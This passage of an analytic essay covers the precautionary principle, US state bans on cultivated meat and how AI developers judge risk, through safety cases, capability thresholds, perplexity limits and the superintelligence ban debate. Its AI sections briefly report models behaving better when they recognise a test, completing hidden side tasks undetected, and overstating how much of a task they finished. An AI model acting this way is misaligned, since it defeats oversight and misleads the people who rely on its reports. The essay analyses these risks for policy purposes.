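In its weak form, the precautionary principle prevents a company from winning merely by pointing out that the science is incomplete. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator must still show that the threat is credible. Hardly anyone objects to this form of the principle, because the larger a possible harm is, the less likely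 it has to be to justify acting.

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent should bear this burden once the activity raises a threat of harm. If the proponent can't show that the activity is safe enough, the regulator refuses it. Kass's argument about cloning has the same structure, except that widespread repugnance shifts the burden instead of a threat of harm.

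Sunstein objects that doing nothing carries risks too. In 1977 a strict reading of the strong precautionary principle would have forbidden the government both to require airbags, since they might kill children, and not to require them, since thousands of people would die in crashes. The principle seems to settle such questions only because people usually think of just one of the dangers. In 2002 Zambia's government refused American food aid because it contained GM maize, but this was not obviously the cautious choice when nearly three million Zambians were short of food.

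Placing the burden of proof only on whoever wants a change would remove the contradiction. But this is Whately's old presumption in favour of existing institutions, and it needs its own defence, because existing arrangements also kill people. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would instead apply the precautionary principle only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, one option could be catastrophic, and people would lose little by choosing the safe one. This is sensible, but the principle then covers far fewer cases, and people who want to refuse a technology seldom agree with its makers about how much would be lost without it.

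It seems better to ask who can most easily get the evidence. A drug company has the drug, the data and the money for a trial, so it is reasonable to make the company prove its case, as long as regulators remember that patients may die waiting. The strong principle works much worse when the company cannot tell what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

### Banning cultivated meat

In December 2023 Italy banned cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells in a tank of nutrients. The government cited the precautionary principle, although no company had yet applied to sell the meat in the EU. Several American states have since banned it too, without having to show that it is dangerous.

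In May 2024, Florida became the first state to ban cultivated meat. The Californian company Upside Foods wanted to sell its cultivated chicken there and already had federal permission. The appeal court's opinion on the ban, *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (Brasher, 2026), records that the Food and Drug Administration had "no questions" about the chicken's safety and that the US Department of Agriculture had approved its label and inspects the plant. Selling cultivated meat in Florida is now a crime, and a restaurant that serves it can lose its permit.

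The politicians behind the bans gave various reasons. In *Governor DeSantis Signs Legislation to Keep Lab-Grown Meat Out of Florida* (Florida Governor's Office, 2024), Governor Ron DeSantis promised to "save our beef" and fight "the global elite's plan" to make people eat lab-grown meat. His agriculture commissioner wanted to protect farmers, and after the appeal ruling he called the products "untested" and "synthetic" (Southeast AgNet, *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge*, 2026). Nebraska's governor said the idea of a meat substitute "makes no sense" (Nebraska Governor's Office, *Gov. Pillen, Sen. DeKay and NDA Director Vinton Celebrate Passage*). The sponsor of a South Dakota bill feared a "takeover of the livestock industry" (Western Livestock Journal, *SD governor vetoes bill that would ban lab-grown meat*).

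Most of these objections rest on explicit reasons rather than gut feeling. Protecting ranchers from competition, for example, is an explicit reason, whether or not it is a good one. The closest to an open gut reaction came from a spokesman for Wisconsin's Farm Bureau, who said "it's just gross", according to Green Queen's *Wisconsin Governor Vetoes Bill Attempting to Ban Cultivated Meat*. He then called for labelling standards, which would let people who feel as he does avoid the product.

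The safety reasons are the weakest. Calling cultivated meat "untested" is hard to square with the federal review, though no review can show what happens to people who eat it for thirty years. According to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026), Upside's lawsuit alleges that Florida did not even cite a concern that the meat was less healthy or safe than ordinary meat when it passed its law. Nebraska's ban works by classing the product as "adulterated", as CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) explains, a word that usually describes food that is contaminated or not what it claims to be. Unlike an ethics board, which has to find some risk before it can disguise a feeling as a finding about risk, a legislature can simply define a product as risky.

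If the Department of Agriculture had refused to inspect Upside's plant because officials found the chicken disgusting, a court would very probably have overturned the decision under *State Farm*. Florida's legislature does not have to meet that standard. When a law neither restricts a basic right nor singles out a protected group, American courts ask only whether it could have a rational basis, and the Supreme Court held in 1993 that "rational speculation unsupported by evidence" is enough. People usually defend this difference by pointing out that voters can remove legislators, but Upside's managers and workers in California can't vote in Florida.

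Upside mainly argued that federal law overrides the ban. The Poultry Products Inspection Act stops states from adding their own requirements for ingredients, or for the premises and operations of an inspected plant. The appeal court held in March 2026 that Florida had probably done neither, because it had banned a product without telling Upside how to make it. Brasher compares the ban to state bans on horsemeat and on foie gras from force-fed birds, which other appeal courts had upheld. The slightly odd result is that a state can forbid the chicken altogether but would probably break federal law by telling Upside which cells to use.

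The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* points out that the court was ruling only on Upside's request to suspend the ban during the lawsuit. The court was not deciding whether the ban was wise, or whether it was constitutional in every respect. The trial judge had by then dismissed the claims about federal poultry law but let a claim proceed under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. If the ban discriminates, Florida will have to show that it serves a legitimate local purpose that no fairer law could achieve.

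The politicians' reasons could hurt them on this claim, because their speeches about saving Florida's beef are evidence that the state wanted to shield its own farmers from outside competition. Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit* covers both the speeches and the judge's decision to let the claim go ahead. A legislator who had said only that the meat was revolting would have given Upside less evidence to use. Florida can reply that its ban applies equally to producers in the state, but it has no such producers.

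Texas's ban has fared similarly. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed the claim based on poultry law but let the Commerce Clause claim proceed (Institute for Justice, *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban*, 2026). The same month, a federal court struck down Texas's labelling rules for meat substitutes made from plants, insects or fungi (Oklahoma Farm Report, *Alternative Proteins*, 2026). Because labels are speech, Texas had to show that its rules served a substantial interest and restricted no more speech than necessary, and it failed. For now, Texas therefore needs better reasons to regulate the labels on meat substitutes than to ban cultivated chicken.

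South Dakota came closest to treating unease as a reason for a closer look. Both houses of its legislature passed a permanent ban on lab-grown meat, but Governor Larry Rhoden vetoed it in February 2026. DRG News (2026) quotes him as saying that he would not eat the product himself, but that it is against the state's values "to ban products just because we don't like them." He proposed a five-year moratorium to allow further study, and the legislature agreed. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, the moratorium runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2031, and violators face up to 30 days in jail.

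A pause for study is reasonable if someone does the study. The WTO's rule on provisional measures requires a country to look for the missing evidence. But according to Stone, Christopherson and Whitest's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, South Dakota forbids using state money for research on cultivated meat, but exempts its public universities. If the universities do nothing, the state will know no more when the moratorium ends in 2031 than it does now, and the moratorium will have served only as a temporary ban.

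As of late 2026, eight states have passed bans on cell-cultured meat. The bans in Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska are permanent, Indiana's and Texas's expire in 2027, and South Dakota's is a moratorium. A ninth state, Louisiana, has passed a ban that takes effect only if the US Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional. The Commerce Clause claims against Florida and Texas were still undecided in May. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicted in October that Florida's success would encourage other states to copy its ban.

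The bans have so far had very little effect on what people eat. According to CSG Midwest, nobody in the United States was producing cultivated meat for sale in April 2026. A state would therefore lose little by waiting until there is a product to judge, though a ban also appears to do little immediate harm. But a law passed now may discourage companies from developing the product, and then nobody will find out whether people would have got used to it.

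Many states have chosen labels instead. In June 2026, Arizona's governor signed a law requiring packages to disclose that the meat came from cultivated cells (Giddens, 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*). A label deals with most of what Roeser would worry about, since nobody has to eat the meat unknowingly. It doesn't help ranchers who fear losing customers, or satisfy people who think growing meat in a tank is wrong whoever eats it. Florida may have to tell the court which of these purposes its ban serves and why a label would not have been enough.

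## How much do reviews of AI systems rest on unstated judgement?

Florida has to defend its ban in court because it refused a product. A company that releases an AI model seldom has to defend that decision, but some American states now make the largest developers put their reasoning in writing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

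These laws largely leave developers to decide how much risk is too much. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to check whether the company drew the right conclusion from them.

### An argument built from estimates

A developer can present its reasoning as a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would not try. Each of these arguments rests on narrower claims, which rest on test results, records or expert opinion.

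Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. One of the report's main claims is that severe *misalignment* running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Four narrower claims support the main one. Experience with earlier models and tests of the finished models each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

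Someone has to judge whether these four claims add up to "very unlikely". Suppose a sceptic starts at even odds and each claim divides the odds by three. If the claims are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. But the claims might share a weakness, such as models behaving better when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. In the worst case, the last three claims would then add nothing to the first, and the probability would stay at 25 per cent.

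Other parts of a safety case are matters of fact, and they can fail too. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, so its case for releasing them depends on filters that block such help. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August report disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats and downgraded a verdict the company had given in February. Anyone who checked whether the filters were on could have found this gap without expert intuition.

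### When the tests run out

Anthropic also sets a threshold for models that could automate AI research, because AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can oversee it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. In practice, the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

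This decision used to rely heavily on automated tests. But recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them, so Anthropic did not run them on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in September, says the "most significant factor" was its own staff's experience of using the model in their daily work. It did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. Other testers have the same difficulty, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

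Anthropic partly explains the staff's impression by saying that the model often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how much of a task it has finished and ignores important instructions. But it quotes no examples, so an outsider can't tell how serious these faults are or how soon a better model might be free of them.

In one case, staff's impression of a model disagreed with its test score. Anthropic tests whether models can find the causes of real problems that its engineers once solved, and thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, yet staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suspected that the test understated Mythos 5.1's ability, perhaps because the model tends to investigate more briefly. This was the cautious choice because it credited the model with more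 ability, not less. A company would deserve more suspicion if it trusted its staff only when they found a model less capable than its scores suggested.

Anthropic has surveyed its staff too and reported the results in its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Employees know the work better than anyone, but their employer wants to release the model, and they are judging whether it could do their own jobs. Their answers may also be very different if they are asked whether the model could replace them today or whether it could replace a junior colleague after three months of work on the model's tools. Anthropic could let employees answer anonymously and, as research on accountability suggests, ask them before they know what management thinks.

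An outside reviewer can reach a different verdict from similar evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

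The public can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So some of the judgement that looks unstated to outsiders rests on reasons that were withheld from them. As with the hospital reviewer who hides her reason to protect a friend, the remedy is to let someone trustworthy hear the reasons in private.

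### Experts who disagree about weapons

It is harder to judge whether a model could help design a new biological or chemical weapon, because nobody can safely run the decisive test. Anthropic asks whether the model could stand in for the rare experts such a project would need. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than it had been for earlier models.

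The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. In another exercise, five teams planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired an expert in using language models with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

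Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap in the crop exercise, but still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Its reviewers had found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and missed how errors build up over a long project. These are sensible reasons, but there is no formula for weighing them against the exercise, which could be taken as a sign that the model already does much of a specialist's job.

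Anthropic nevertheless kept the extra restrictions on biology that it had introduced with Mythos 5. This is reasonable by the arithmetic used for the hospital's plans. Restricting some biology questions gives up much less than withholding the whole model, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify it. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that it could help a beginner cause severe harm. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests designed to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Precautions like these make it less important to judge exactly where the threshold lies, at least while their drawbacks stay small.

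### A number for intelligence

If so much depends on impressions, it is tempting to look for a number instead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Testers show the model some text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each word fragment that actually came next. Then

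loss = the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for the company's own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

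On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen over time, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

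Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit by itself because it covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good results and can make it far more capable without changing the loss. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on that index and Mythos 5.1 about 162, so the gap between the two OpenAI models is nearly half of Anthropic's gain over more than two years.

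Kaplan also thought that a cap on the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, and that the measure would be easy to game. A company has to keep its loss *high* to stay within the limit, and each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so it could choose code that is harder to predict.

Other evidence mostly supports Kaplan. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the pace of the best ones. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve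 the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

The number still has some use. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it as a natural thing to track, and thezvi thinks it is useful even if nobody can yet compare it between companies. A sudden fall in a company's loss would be a good reason to examine its next model closely.

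### What a checkable rule leaves out

A simple rule is easy to check because it leaves out most of what matters, and people under pressure will exploit whatever it leaves out. A person using judgement can consider everything, but their own interest in the answer can then influence their decision.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the computing work that a slowdown should restrict. Counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade, but the company would then have no reason to use its remaining computing power for safety research. Exempting safety research would solve that problem, but somebody would have to decide what qualifies. They accept a fuzzy boundary and would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI.

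One way to combine the two is to let judgement add caution but never remove it. Under the rule for sick children, a doctor's gut feeling can prevent a child from being cleared, but it can't clear a child who has a worrying sign. Similarly, a company could agree to pause for review whenever a model passes a set score or experienced staff are alarmed by it. This would cause more pauses than either test alone, so it is only worthwhile if the reviews are reasonably quick.

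No score completely removes the need for judgement. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and somebody will have to decide when they can't. The score also doesn't show where danger begins. When OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

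Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as its own risk teams have. Hosting them seems more promising than adding another score, because they could question the people whose impressions decide the outcome of a review.

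### Safety first, or evidence of danger first?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work, and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and many people from outside the field.

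The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong precautionary principle does. Supporters want AI companies to carry the same burden as drug companies. They also argue that there may be no second chance if people lose control of a superintelligent system. Critics can't easily demonstrate the danger beforehand, since the companies hold most of the evidence. METR's redactions show that even an invited reviewer may be unable to publish that evidence.

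Opponents reply that a developer can't prove the safety of something nobody has built. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared calling for regulation of advanced AI to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925. Engineers made jets safe by building them and studying what went wrong, and he expected AI to become safe the same way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against the proposed ban in a debate with the institute's president, Max Tegmark, partly on the grounds that superintelligence is too vague a concept to regulate.

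LeCun's comparison fairly shows how hard it is to write detailed rules for an unknown machine. It is a weaker reason to go ahead, because investigators can learn from an airliner crash, while an AI disaster might leave nobody alive to investigate. But the vagueness is still a problem. If nobody can say what evidence would create a consensus, the first condition is in practice a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

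People who take the risks seriously also disagree about the burden of proof. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns of grave dangers from AI but criticises people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the answer, though he has since called for companies to slow down together. Altman and Brockman's second principle puts the burden on developers, but only one step at a time. A company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough for the next model, not for every future one. This standard is easier to meet and to check, but it offers little protection if a dangerous ability appears suddenly between one model and the next, which Anthropic lists as a possibility among the limitations of its risk report.

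Under the statement's second condition, the public could refuse superintelligence without saying why, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. Critics object that this lets a gut feeling block a technology that might cure diseases, and lets the wording of a poll decide the outcome. In a survey that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of American adults wanted superhuman AI to be developed either never or only once it was proven safe and controllable. People can easily agree that something should be "proven safe" when the question doesn't mention what they might lose by waiting.

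The condition makes more sense as a claim about consent than about evidence. A patient may refuse an operation without giving the surgeon a reason, because it is her body. The condition's supporters think everyone should have a say in superintelligence because it would affect everyone. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the patient's refusal, the public's would also bind people who want the technology, including some who may die without it.

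### Which AI judgements get corrected

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, a regular environment and quick, clear feedback, suit some judgements about AI much better than others.

| Judgement | When people find out if they were wrong |
|---|---|
| This model can't fix this bug by itself | Within hours |
| Users won't get past this filter | Often within days or weeks, if somebody tries and reports it |
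| AI has not doubled the pace of our research | After months, and then unclearly |
| This model couldn't help design a new weapon | Perhaps never, or in a disaster |
| People could keep control of a superintelligence | Only after somebody builds one |

Anthropic's engineers are therefore good judges of whether Mythos 5.1 can do their work today, because they hand it tasks all the time and soon see the mistakes. They learn much less from this experience about whether the whole company is speeding up, and Anthropic admits that its indicators lag. The engineers' sense of what a model can't do also goes out of date with each new model, as the saturated tests did.

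Feedback about a model's intentions may be misleading as well as slow. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, each test makes the staff more confident but no more accurate. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best of the models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Years without a catastrophe are also limited evidence of safety, since the space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster.

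Staff could at least track how accurate their judgements are when the outcome can be checked. Before each release, they could write down the probability that outsiders will get past a filter within a month, or that the next model will score above 85 per cent on the test of real engineering problems. After a few releases, the company would know whose unease about filters to take seriously. It still wouldn't know whose unease or confidence about superintelligence to trust, because the confident people have had no more practice at judging it than the fearful ones.
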